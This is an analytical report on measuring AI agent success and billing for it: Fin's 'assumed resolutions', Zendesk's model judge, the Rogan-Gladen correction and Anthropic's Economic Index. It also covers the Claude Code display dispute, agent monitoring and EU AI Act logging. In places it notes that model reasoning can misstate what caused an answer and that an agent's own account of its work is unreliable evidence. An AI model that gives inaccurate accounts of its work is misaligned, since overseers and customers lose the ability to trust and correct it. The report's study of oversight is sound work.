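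Some companies now bill customers based on that inference. One of them sells Fin, an agent that answers customers by chat, email and phone. The company was called Intercom until it took the agent's name, and Fin's help pages still use the old one. Salesforce (2026) agreed in June to buy the company for about $3.6 billion. The sale had closed by 10 September, according to Dina (2026) in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*.

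### What Fin charges for

Intercom charges $0.99 for most of what it calls Fin's outcomes, and at most once per conversation. The main kind of outcome is a resolution. Intercom counts one when, after Fin's last answer, the customer either confirms that the answer was satisfactory (a confirmed resolution) or leaves without asking for more help (an assumed resolution). Both cost the same.

A reply such as "Ok thanks" counts as confirmation that the problem is resolved. A follow-up question or a request for a person means the problem is still open. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, even in another billing period, Intercom removes the charge. It also charges nothing if Fin only returned a greeting, or if Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replied.

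A customer's silence therefore counts as success after the agent gives an answer but not after it asks a question. That makes some sense, since a customer who has only been asked a question hasn't got what they came for. But it also means that when a customer is about to give up, the vendor earns $0.99 if the agent guesses which kettle they mean and nothing if it asks.

Intercom says that if a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and leaves, this counts as an assumed resolution and the business pays. If Fin detects the frustration and passes the conversation to a person, the business doesn't pay, and Intercom recommends setting up rules to make these handoffs more likely. Intercom promises more on Fin's pricing page, *Get the #1 AI Agent*, where it tells buyers they "Only pay when Fin resolves the issue end to end" or completes a handoff they configured. Further down the page, however,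 it defines a resolution as no further request for help.

The charge also stands when a member of staff steps in to correct a wrong answer, unless the customer had asked for more help. One buyer objected to this in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* (bosbeest, 2025), a thread on Intercom's forum. Intercom had told customers at an event in May 2025 that a conversation wouldn't count as resolved if a colleague replied after Fin, but it said in the thread that this statement was a mistake. A single complaint doesn't show how often staff have to correct Fin, but anyone who had budgeted on the earlier statement would have underestimated the bill.

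Intercom promises in the help article that it won't charge if the customer asks for a human at any point. But elsewhere in the article it makes an exception for when Fin is set to collect information before the handover. If the customer stops replying at that stage, the conversation still counts as resolved.

Intercom also charges for some outcomes that aren't resolutions. A business pays $0.99 when Fin follows a procedure, written by the business, that ends by handing the customer to a person. In a 2026 post about outcomes as this wider unit, Intercom gave its average resolution rate as 67%. Under the company's definition, that figure includes everyone who stopped replying after an answer.

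There is a reasonable case for charging when a customer leaves without confirming that the problem was solved. Many people who get what they need probably close the window without saying so, and a vendor paid only for confirmed successes would do a lot of unpaid work or raise its price. Intercom also reports the assumed and confirmed rates separately, so a business can see how much of its bill comes from assumed resolutions.

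### Zendesk's extra check

Zendesk, which sells customer-service software with its own agents, also checks first that no follow-up has arrived, but then has a language model judge the conversation. Under the tiers Zendesk introduced on 18 May 2026, the model evaluates the text after 72 hours without a follow-up. If it finds that the agent resolved the request satisfactorily, the conversation is a verified resolution. Otherwise, it is a "contained" resolution, which doesn't count against the Zendesk customer's resolution allowance. Conversations that a human agent had to finish don't count against the allowance either.

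This gives the buyer some protection that Fin's definition lacks. But Zendesk runs the check and benefits when a conversation passes, so a buyer would want to know how often the judge approves a conversation that wasn't resolved.

Suppose the kitchen shop had three conversations last month:

- A customer asks how to descale a kettle. The agent gives the right instructions, and the customer closes the window and descales the kettle.
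- A customer asks why a refund promised two weeks ago hasn't arrived. The agent quotes the general refund policy. The customer gives up and asks their bank to reverse the original payment.
- The customer with the leaking October kettle is told that the shop has refunded their kettle. They write "Ok thanks", not knowing that the agent refunded the wrong one.

| Conversation | Fin | Zendesk |
|---|---|---|
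| Solved | Assumed resolution, $0.99 | Verified if the judge approves, so it uses the allowance |
| Abandoned in frustration | Assumed resolution, $0.99 | Contained if the judge notices that the question went unanswered, so it is free |
| Wrongly reassured | Confirmed resolution, $0.99 | Probably verified, so it uses the allowance |

Fin charges for all three. If the second customer had typed "this is useless", Fin might have detected the frustration and escalated the conversation at no charge. The shop can therefore pay more when unhappy customers don't express their frustration.

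The agent did the most damage in the third conversation, even though that conversation's record has the strongest evidence of success, the customer's own confirmation. Zendesk's 72-hour period is too short to catch the error, because the customer expects the money within five working days and has no reason to check before then. When $40 arrives instead of $65, the customer may return to the same conversation, and Intercom would then remove its charge. The published rule doesn't cover a customer who phones the shop or sends a new email instead.

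### Five meanings of "completed"

Companies use "task completion" for measurements that can disagree about the same run. Here is the refund of order 4471 under five of them:

| Measure | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports that it is done | Its final answer | Success |
| The user stops asking | Messages after that answer | Success |
| A model judge approves | The conversation, sometimes with tool results | Success, unless the judge also gets the list of orders |
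| The database is in the right state | The shop's order and payment records | Failure |
| The problem does not return | Later contact through any channel | Failure, once the customer notices |

The agent's own report costs nothing to collect but is worth little. The user's silence is better evidence, since it comes from somebody with an interest in the result, but people also go quiet because they have given up or believed something false. (Some companies also train models on signals like these.)

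The errors a model judge can catch depend on the records it is given. The refund looks fine from the conversation alone. If the judge also has the result of `find_orders`, which requires content capture, it could detect that the customer wrote "October" and the agent refunded a November order.

Checking the database is the best option for refunds, but somebody has to work out what the database should show. The shop could write a rule that compares the refunded order's date with any month the customer mentioned. That rule would catch this mistake but not other kinds, and it wouldn't help with the descaling question, where nothing in the database should change.

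Whether the problem returns is the measure closest to what the shop cares about. But the shop has to wait weeks to find out, and it has to connect a phone call in December to a chat in November. The measure also misses customers who went to their bank and will never write again.

The same week of conversations can have five different completion rates, depending on how completion is measured, so a buyer needs to know which measure each of two vendors used before comparing their percentages.

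### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A model judge marks some successful conversations as failed and some failed ones as successful, and these mistakes don't cancel out. Its sensitivity is the share of successful conversations it marks as successful, and its specificity is the share of failed conversations it marks as failed.

Take 100 conversations, of which the agent really resolved 60. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 approves 54 of those. With a specificity of 0.6, it correctly rejects 24 of the 40 failures and approves the other 16. It has approved 70 in all, so the dashboard shows 70%. In general,

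observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, that is (0.7 + 0.6 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 60%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits the formula to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

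If a vendor charged for each approval by this judge, the shop would pay for 16 failures and get six real successes free. If all 100 customers had stopped replying after an answer, the shop would pay for all 100 under Fin's rule. That would be $99 for 60 solved problems, or $1.65 each.

The size and direction of the error depend on how good the agent is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low success rates and understates high ones. This judge overstates rates below 80% and understates rates above it. It also makes improvements look smaller. If the true rate rose from 60% to 70%, the observed rate would rise only from 70% to 75%, and a manager might wrongly conclude that the work had hardly been worth doing.

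To estimate a judge's sensitivity and specificity, someone has to establish the true result for a sample of conversations and compare it with the judge's labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of peer reviews, did this with GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs drawn from different reviewers were similar. People had labelled 164 pairs. The model correctly labelled 61 of the 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of the 94 others (a specificity of 0.968). The researchers then used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs.

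The sample often needs to be larger than people expect. Suppose the judge in the example reads 10,000 conversations, and staff label a random 200 of them. The corrected rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula, so it isn't clearly different from the uncorrected 70%. If the shop used only the 200 human labels, the margin would be about 7 points. This judge makes so many mistakes that correcting for them adds more uncertainty than its 10,000 verdicts remove. If its sensitivity and specificity were each 0.95, the margin would fall to about 3.5 points, and the judge would be well worth using.

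Another method, PPI++, makes better use of a weak judge. It starts with the success rate in the human labels and adjusts it according to whether the judge approved a larger share of the full set than of the labelled sample. In this example, it would reduce the margin to about 6 points.

### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is zero for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When this divisor is close to zero, small changes in the observed rate produce large changes in the corrected rate. With a sensitivity of 0.72 and a specificity of 0.32, an observed rate of 70% corresponds to a true rate of 50%, and an observed rate of 71% to a true rate of 75%. The formula can also return a negative number. If the judge with a specificity of 0.6 approved only 35% of conversations, the corrected rate would be −10%. That can happen by chance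 in a small sample, but in a large one it means the assumed error rates are wrong.

A judge's error rates measured on one agent may not apply to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro benchmark questions. When Mistral Large judged the biology answers, its sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with shared error rates, one comparison indicated with apparent confidence that the better model was worse.

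A shop could make the same mistake after an upgrade. Suppose the new agent solves 60% of problems, like the old one, but writes more convincingly, so the judge's specificity falls from 0.6 to 0.4. The observed rate rises to 78%. If the shop corrects it with the old error rates, the result is 76%, a 16-point improvement that didn't happen. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before trusting a comparison, which requires much of the labelling that sharing the error rates was supposed to avoid.

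The hardest problem in customer service is getting correct labels. Lee and colleagues assume that people can tell whether a response is correct, and treat human verdicts as the truth. An employee who reads only the text of the refund conversation will approve it, just as the judge did. The correction then adjusts the judge's rate to match human readers' opinion, and any mistake they share with the judge stays in the result. Labellers need the order and payment records for conversations that lead to a payment or refund, and for many others somebody would have to ask the customer.

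### Anthropic's estimates from real use

Anthropic uses a model judge on a much larger scale, and for a different purpose. Its Economic Index is a series of reports on what people do with Claude and what that could mean for jobs and productivity. For the January report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude assess a million conversations from its consumer product, Claude.ai, and a million transcripts from the interface businesses use to build on its models. Both samples came from 13 to 20 November 2025. Claude judged 67% of the consumer conversations and 49% of the business transcripts successful.

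The first number happens to match Intercom's average, but Intercom counts customers who stopped asking, and Anthropic counts conversations that a model approved.

Anthropic suggests that the gap between 67% and 49% arises because a Claude.ai conversation can run over many turns, so the user can clarify the request and the model can correct a mistake. Part of the gap may also come from how the data are recorded. Business requests arrive with nothing to link them, so each exchange is judged alone, even if it comes from the middle of a longer session. If an agent takes forty steps to repair a program, the judge might receive only step 12, where the program is still broken. A low success rate for such steps is weak evidence of how often the whole job succeeds.

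Success also falls as tasks get longer. In the business data it drops from about 60% for tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% for tasks of five hours or more, and the fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. On Claude.ai success declines more slowly, and extrapolating the line puts the 50% point at about 19 hours. Claude estimated both task length and success, so both axes of the chart depend on its judgement.

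People also bring Claude the work they expect it to handle, not a random sample of tasks, so the observed success rate can be higher than it would be on everything they might have asked. Anthropic points out that a better model might not raise the rate, since users could give it harder versions of the same tasks.

Anthropic checked the judge for consumer conversations against a human researcher's ratings, using a small set of transcripts from users who had given permission by submitting feedback. It checked the judge for business data on internal and synthetic examples. For task success, the model's ratings matched people's better when it was given a simple question than an elaborate one. Anthropic describes the measures as "directionally accurate" and warns against treating them as exact. People who send feedback have probably had an unusually good or bad experience, which is easier to classify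 than an ordinary conversation, so the judge may well do worse on the full million.

The description of these checks doesn't include a sensitivity or specificity, and the correction can't be applied without them. Two invented judges show how much could depend on this:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate, Claude.ai | Corrected rate, business transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 54% | 18% |
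| 0.8 | 0.9 | 81% | 56% |

Claude.ai remains ahead in both rows. This supports Anthropic's claim about direction only if the judge is as accurate on whole conversations as on isolated exchanges, which seems unlikely. Neither row is an estimate of Claude's accuracy.

The level matters because Anthropic uses it to estimate productivity growth. The company had estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth over the next decade. Adjusting for the tasks at which Claude fails lowered that to about 1.0 point. A judge that was too generous or too strict would make this estimate too high or too low as well.

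In March, Anthropic (2026) applied the same measure to conversations from February 2026. People who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. The gap was about 3 points when comparing the same kinds of task, and about 4 after further adjusting for model, country and type of use. Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better, but notes that those who got poor results may have stopped using it.

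The judge's errors alone could produce a gap of this size. If both groups truly succeeded 60% of the time, but the judge's sensitivity was 0.90 for new users and 0.97 for experienced ones, the measured success rates would differ by about 4 points. Sensitivity might differ because, for instance, experienced users state what they want more clearly, which makes a success easier to recognise.

By June, Anthropic (2026) was warning that "Chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people are using AI", because more work now happens in long agent sessions. It had also begun to survey users and linked about 9,700 respondents to samples of their sessions. The published findings cover respondents' jobs, skills and expectations, but Anthropic could use the same link to ask people whether a particular session had succeeded and compare their answers with the judge's.

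### Asking the customers who went quiet

Intercom and Zendesk can define a resolution however they like in their contracts, but meeting that definition doesn't show that a customer's problem was solved. The forum complaint is only an anecdote. A business that wants to know whether its own customers stop replying because their problems were solved needs to test this.

The obvious test is to pick 200 assumed resolutions at random and email those customers a week later to ask whether the problem was solved. Suppose 60 reply and 42 of them say yes. That is 70% of the replies, but the 140 who didn't reply might all have said no or all have said yes, so the share for all 200 could be anywhere from 21% to 91%. Customers who are still angry may be more likely to reply, or they may have stopped reading the shop's emails. A short question inside the chat might get more replies, but it would come too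 early for the customer with the two kettles.

The shop can narrow this range with records that the agent's vendor may not have. For all 200 customers, it can check whether they wrote or phoned again about the same product within a month, whether staff later changed the refund, and whether their bank reversed a payment. If at least one of these happened with 30 of the customers, at least 15% of the assumed resolutions would have been wrong. At $0.99 each, the shop would have paid $29.70 for them, probably much less than it would spend on fixing those customers' problems.

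## Showing users what an agent is doing: the Claude Code display dispute

The refund customer might have caught the shop's mistake if the agent had shown them an order number. In early 2026, programmers who use Claude Code complained that it was also showing them too little. The agent used to print the name of every file it read and every pattern it searched for. Version 2.1.20, which Anthropic released on 27 January, replaced these details with lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern". The session log still contained the details, but users could no longer see on screen which files the agent had opened.

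The entry for that version in Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) mentions only the tense of these summaries, which is "Reading" while the agent works and "Read" once it has finished. Many users had to work out for themselves where the names had gone. One of them, dinp, wrote on Hacker News that they had felt like "the only person going crazy".

Anthropic first tried to fix the problem by changing verbose mode, which had previously printed much more than file names. Cherny said it would now show file paths, while the remaining detail moved to a separate view that opens with Ctrl+O. Another user reported that this worked as of version 2.1.39, released on 10 February. The change annoyed a second group of users, who had relied on the old verbose mode, including one whose scripts logged its output and would now need rewriting. Cherny conceded that "we probably should have renamed it".

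From 17 February, Claude Code also showed the current file or search pattern beneath the summary line while the agent was working on it. The name disappeared when the line collapsed. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, the documentation for an unofficial patch that puts the names back, notes that the harness already had them and discarded them. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) describes an open-source monitoring tool that appeared in response to the same change.

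### The case for a quieter screen

Cherny argued that the old display suited a weaker agent. He said that when Claude Code came out, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, whereas Opus 4.6 often ran for minutes, hours or even days. It also made many more tool calls, and he said users did not want to "drown in a sea of log output" to find the few lines that mattered to them. Terminals have little space and a single font size, and some are slow. Anthropic therefore wanted to show the most relevant information first and the rest on request.

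Anthropic's staff had used the new display for over a month before the release. They may not be representative of users, though, since people who build an agent probably have a better idea than most of what it is doing when they see only a short summary. Cherny wrote, without giving figures, that most users preferred the new display but that it had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

Some users welcomed the change. One who ran at least five agents all day couldn't keep up with what each was doing and preferred to test the results. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that with the first version you had to "closely monitor every single little thing", and recalled reading every permission prompt extremely carefully. If agents now need less supervision, a display designed for constant supervision will show a lot of text that nobody reads.

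### What the objectors wanted to see

Most of the objectors wanted only the file names. A chief technology officer posting as btown told Cherny that in a large company's code, files with "payment" in their names can belong to quite different parts of the business, so the first files an agent opens show whether it is working on the right part. Btown wanted to see those names in the first three seconds and then switch to another session.

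Suppose an agent that starts in the wrong place wastes ten minutes. Three seconds is 0.5% of that time, so looking at the screen for three seconds is worthwhile if it catches a bad start more than once in 200 runs. Watching for the whole ten minutes would almost never be worthwhile. So btown could accept nearly everything Cherny said about long runs and still want the names shown at the beginning.

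Other users described similar habits. One, steinnes, had often noticed the agent reading the wrong files, interrupted it and supplied the missing context, saving thousands of tokens. Another pressed Escape when the agent began searching an entire directory tree for something the user could have told it.

Several people asked how "Read 4 files" could be useful to anyone. Cherny replied that Anthropic didn't want to hide everything, and that it might be able to hide more as models improved. The count's one use, which he didn't mention, is as a sign that an agent may have read too little before editing. A user who sees an agent make ten edits after reading a single file has some reason to worry, as Vanik did when he measured reads per edit. But the count doesn't show whether the agent read the right files.

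### Interrupting, checking and disputing

A live display, a summary and a complete log are useful at different times. In the refund run, they might look like this:

| Record | What the customer receives | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Live display | "Refunding order 4471", as the tool starts | Interrupt, if there is time |
| Summary afterwards | "Refunded $40 for order 4471" | Check the result and ask for a correction |
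| Complete log | The messages, the list of orders, the tool calls and their results | Dispute the shop's account of what happened |

A live display helps only while the user can still change the outcome. In Claude Code, pressing Escape stops the current response or tool call and keeps the work done so far, according to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*. This helps when the agent is on a long search in the wrong directory, but it would not have helped the refund customer. The payment took 0.80 seconds and would have gone through before the customer had found their order number to compare. For fast actions that are hard to reverse, the harness has to require the user's approval first.

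Interrupting the agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. Claude Code has a separate rewind feature that restores earlier versions of files, but Pearce notes in *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* that it covers only changes made with the agent's own editing tools. If the agent deleted a file with a shell command, rewinding won't bring it back.

A summary is quicker to read than a log, but it can leave out important details. By default, Claude Code reduces calls to some outside services to a line like "Called slack 3 times". The user can't tell from this line whether the agent read three messages or sent three to colleagues.

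Some short displays have been misleading. Before a fix in March, a command could switch to a folder outside the project and then do something else, while the permission prompt offered only to allow reading from that folder. In April, Anthropic changed the transcript to show in full any multi-line shell command that starts with a comment, because a harmless comment could otherwise disguise the commands below it. In both cases, a user who carefully read everything on the screen could still have approved or overlooked the wrong thing.

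A summary's reliability also depends on who writes it. The harness produces "Read 3 files" by counting, so the number should be right. In April Anthropic introduced a `/focus` command, which shows only the user's last prompt, a one-line summary of the tool calls with the size of each edit, and the agent's final response. The model writes fuller final messages in this view because it is told that the user will see nothing else. The user then depends more on the agent's own account of its work, which was the least reliable evidence in the refund run.

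### Keeping the complete log

Claude Code users can get a complete log more easily than most people who deal with agents. The `/export` command turns the current session into readable text. In the newer full-screen display, users can press keys to write the whole conversation to the terminal, with all tool output expanded, or to open it in a text editor.

However, the log may be gone by the time a user needs it. Willison (2025) found that Claude Code deletes session files after 30 days by default, and he set the limit to 99,999 days to keep his 379 MB of them. Transcripts of sessions from Anthropic's desktop app, by contrast, now stay on the user's computer indefinitely unless somebody sets a limit.

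Anthropic may keep its copy for much longer than the user does. It retains a consumer subscriber's data for five years if they allow it to be used to improve models, and for 30 days if not. A subscriber who allowed this and left the other settings alone could discover a problem after six weeks, when only Anthropic still had a record, and would have to ask the other party to the dispute for the evidence.

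Even a log that still exists may be incomplete. Until April, Claude Code did not warn users when it failed to write part of a transcript, for instance because the disk was full. By default, the log also omits the text of the model's reasoning. A company might not accept the logs as proof, because they are plain text files on the user's computer and the user could have edited them.

### Which reasons apply to file names?

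Developers have other reasons to hide a model's reasoning besides the delay that Cherny mentioned. A competitor could train its own model on the full text, and OpenAI named competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the raw reasoning of its o1 model in 2024. Written reasoning can also misstate what caused an answer, so reading it may make a user more confident without making them better informed.

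None of this justifies hiding file names. The harness can print a name without another call to the model. The name shows which file the agent opened, whatever explanation the model gives for opening it. Hiding the name from the screen doesn't stop copying, because the session log also contains it.

The remaining issue is the volume of text. If an agent reads 600 files in a long run and each name takes 30 characters, the names fill 225 lines of an 80-column terminal. One commenter wrote that terminals have been able to print about a megabyte per second for decades, and at that speed the names would print in a fiftieth of a second. (Cherny's remarks about slow terminals were mainly about the full transcript, which is much longer.) But a person would have to scroll past 225 lines to find the one edit they wanted to check. The drawback of showing names is therefore almost entirely that they take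 up the reader's attention, and readers differ in how much attention they want to give.

A saved setting would let each user choose whether to see the detail. Qwen's *Compact Mode Design* compares Claude Code with Qwen Code, a rival agent that shows the detail by default. In Qwen Code, Ctrl+O changes a saved preference, while in Claude Code it opens a temporary view. Several Claude Code users asked Anthropic for finer settings of this kind, and Cherny called one proposal "a cool idea".

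People who want to see more also care about learning and accountability. A user who notices which files the agent missed can mention them in the next prompt. One user had often seen the model list things it needed to examine in its reasoning and then not examine them, and wanted the text back so they could step in. Btown thought it important, "perhaps even at a societal level", that Anthropic let people "feel they have visibility" into where their agents get information. But a display can give people that feeling without helping them notice mistakes.

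### Do people catch mistakes when they can see the steps?

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent first wrote a plan, then carried it out in a simulation. The researchers varied whether participants could take part in the planning, the execution, both or neither.

The agent worked well when the plan was good and users took part in carrying it out. But in one task it chose an itinerary that conflicted with the requirements, and some participants didn't notice, even in the groups involved in the execution. The researchers suggest that people may trust an agent's plan and its results because the plan looks plausible, and so overlook steps that seem convincing but are wrong.

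Each main step of a plan became a single action, so these participants had far less to check than a programmer whose agent makes hundreds of tool calls. However, no real flights or money were at stake, and people may be more careful when they are. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that users will catch an error as long as it is displayed. To notice the wrong itinerary, participants had to compare its details with the task's requirements. Btown's check is easier, because someone who knows the code can recognise a file from the wrong part of it at a glance, though a newcomer might learn nothing from the file's name.

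*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, used a puzzle in which a robot has to move balls between rooms. Each participant went through four sessions in random order, with two plans in each, and rated their trust in the planner before and after receiving more information:

- In two sessions, one with a conventional planning program and one with a language model, participants learned only whether the plan was correct.
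- In another, they also received an explanation, for example that the robot had failed to move one of the balls.
- In the remaining session, they chose between two lines of the plan as the starting point for a revision.

Explanations made participants better at judging plans but had little effect on their trust. Revising the plan showed some potential to raise trust but did not make participants' judgements significantly more accurate.

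The first result is weaker than it sounds, because participants in the session with explanations read whether a plan was correct, and why, before they accepted or rejected it. In the sessions without explanations or revisions, they found out only after deciding. Almost anyone would do better with that information in advance. A deployed agent usually can't supply it, because if the harness could tell that a plan was wrong, it could stop the run itself.

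The result for revisions is more relevant to products. Having a say in a plan may make people feel better about it even when they are no better at finding its faults. A company that judged displays by how much users trusted the agent could therefore pick the wrong design. It would do better to plant known mistakes in some test runs and count how many of those mistakes users caught.

These experiments give more support to displays that help people check a result than to displays that list more steps. For the flight booking, the agent could print each requirement beside the matching detail of the itinerary, such as "arrive before 10:00" next to "arrives 11:40". This would have been shorter than a full trace and made the conflict much easier to see.

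Neither study compared file names with counts while an agent was working, so the evidence in the dispute over Claude Code is still mostly users' testimony. Anthropic could test whether the names help by showing them to a random half of its users for a few weeks. It could then compare how soon people in the two groups stop a search in the wrong place, how many tokens they use and how often they later undo the agent's edits. More interruptions alone wouldn't show that the names helped, since some people might also stop searches that were going well.

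### What 30 deployed agents offer their users

Claude Code stopped showing some names on screen, but users still had the log. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined what 30 widely used agents offered: 12 chat products (including Claude Code), 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

Ten of the 30 agents gave users detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without a detailed record of tool calls. For many of the business platforms, public information did not make clear whether customers could monitor individual runs. Twelve agents offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

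Some products let people watch an agent but not correct it. Once a user gives a task to Perplexity's Comet or to Browser Use, they can't easily intervene until it finishes. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that could run on their own had none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

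Staufer and colleagues worked from public information and correspondence with developers and did not test the agents' behaviour, so a product may have a stop button or a log that its developer never documented. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. The index stops at 31 December 2025, less than four weeks before Claude Code removed the file names. A small software update can change what users see, so these counts may already be wrong for some products.

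The index mostly describes records for the person or company operating the agent. The refund customer is in a weaker position, because the shop chose the agent and controls its log. For 21 of the 30 agents, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. The business platforms generally left that disclosure to the companies that deployed them. A customer who doesn't know that an agent handled their refund is unlikely to ask for a record of what it did.

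## A legal duty to keep logs: the EU AI Act

The kitchen shop can largely choose what to disclose to a customer who asks what its agent did with their refund. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 gives companies less choice, but only for other uses of AI that it classes as high-risk. Companies must build these systems to keep logs, store the logs for at least six months, monitor the systems after sale, report serious incidents and explain certain decisions to the people affected. An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

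The Act divides the duty to keep logs between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. A provider may well rent the underlying model from somebody else.

### When an agent counts as high-risk

The Act has no separate category for agents. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, or if its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The law firm Paul Weiss gives recruitment, emotion recognition and credit scoring as examples from that list. Refunds and programming aren't on it. The same model in the same harness can therefore be high-risk in one company and not in another.

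Article 6 exempts some systems on the Annex III list, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. An agent that converts CVs to a standard layout might qualify. But the exemption never covers profiling, which is the automated processing of someone's data to evaluate their personal characteristics, as when an agent scores job applicants.

An employer can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25, anyone who gives a general-purpose AI system a high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. A company that sells no software may therefore become a provider when a personnel manager instructs a general assistant to rank job applicants.

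For example, a freight company in Hamburg might buy a screening agent from a software firm and use it on 400 applications for a warehouse manager job. The agent reads each CV, looks up the applicant's safety certificate with a search tool, and gives a score from 0 to 100. A recruiter approves the rejection of everyone below 60. One applicant has a valid certificate from Poland, but the tool searches only a German register. It returns "no entry", and the agent scores her 41.

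### What Article 12 requires the agent to record

The central duty takes up one sentence in the European Commission's *Article 12*, part of its online guide to the Act. High-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs have to make the system's operation traceable to a degree appropriate to its intended purpose. Mishcon's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes that the recorded events must serve:

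- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, or may have undergone a substantial modification;
- helping the provider monitor the system after sale;
- helping the deployer monitor it in use.

Article 12 lists what logs must contain only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A hiring agent has no such list, and the Act doesn't define an "event" or mention prompts, reasoning or tool results.

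The software firm has to work out what to record from the three purposes. In the Polish applicant's case, each possible record would help with a different question:

| Record | What it would show about the rejection |
|---|---|
| Times, model version, error flags | Which version scored her, and that nothing crashed |
| Text of her CV as the model received it | Whether the certificate was in the prompt |
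| Result of the certificate search | That the register had no entry for her |
| Score and cut-off | That she had 41 and needed 60 |
| The model's written reasoning | What the model wrote about her, which may not be what caused the score |
| The recruiter's actions | Whether anyone opened her application before rejecting it |

The first row is roughly what a default trace contains. A provider could argue that it satisfies the opening sentence of Article 12, because it is an automatic recording of events. The provider would struggle to argue that it serves the first purpose, because the main risk of a hiring agent is unfair rejection, and the row looks the same whether or not the run unfairly rejected someone. The search result and the score seem almost essential. The case for recording the model's reasoning is weaker, and in many products the software firm wouldn't receive the full text anyway.

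The provider may not need much text to find this fault. Suppose 60 of the 400 applicants hold foreign certificates, and two of them (3%) score 60 or more, compared with 70 of the other 340 (21%). The provider could find this gap from two fields per applicant, the search result and the score, and would then need the text of only a few runs to explain it.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, focuses on the last row of the table. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors aren't enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. In Hamburg, the log might show that the recruiter approved 328 rejections with one click. This matters to a regulator because the Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a record of the agent alone would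 leave out what the recruiter did.

### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do so, both "to the extent such logs are under their control". They must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

Who controls the logs depends on where the agent runs. If it runs on the software firm's servers, the firm probably holds nearly everything, and the employer has only what it can download. If it runs on the employer's machines, the firm may hold nothing. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. An employer would still be wise to secure access in the contract, because the employer has to answer to the applicant.

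Six months can be too short for a hiring dispute. In Germany, a rejected applicant has two months from the rejection to claim compensation for discrimination, then three months from making the claim to sue. Suppose the agent scores the Polish applicant on 10 January 2028, and the company rejects her on 20 May, after interviewing others. If the six months run from the day of the recording, they end on 10 July. She can still make a claim until 20 July and may have until October to sue. A period "appropriate to the intended purpose" should therefore be longer than six months here, but an employer that kept the logs only for the minimum period could delete the evidence before she had decided whether to complain.

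Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have required employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years, eight times the EU minimum. The rule covers both the inputs to a decision and its outputs. This makes it clearer than the EU's about what to keep, because a search result used to score an applicant is plainly an input. But unlike Article 12, California's rule does not require the seller of a hiring tool to build in logging. Singapore published a voluntary framework for agentic AI in January 2026 that advises companies to monitor agents after deployment.

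### Dates now in force, and standards still in draft

The duties for Annex III systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them. According to Cooley, a law firm, the regulation was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, which include hiring agents, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the same two dates for the logging duty.

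The National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a general pause in AI regulation, but it does delay the logging duties by 16 months. Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A firm that changes its agent's model or tools every few weeks probably can't rely on this exemption for long.

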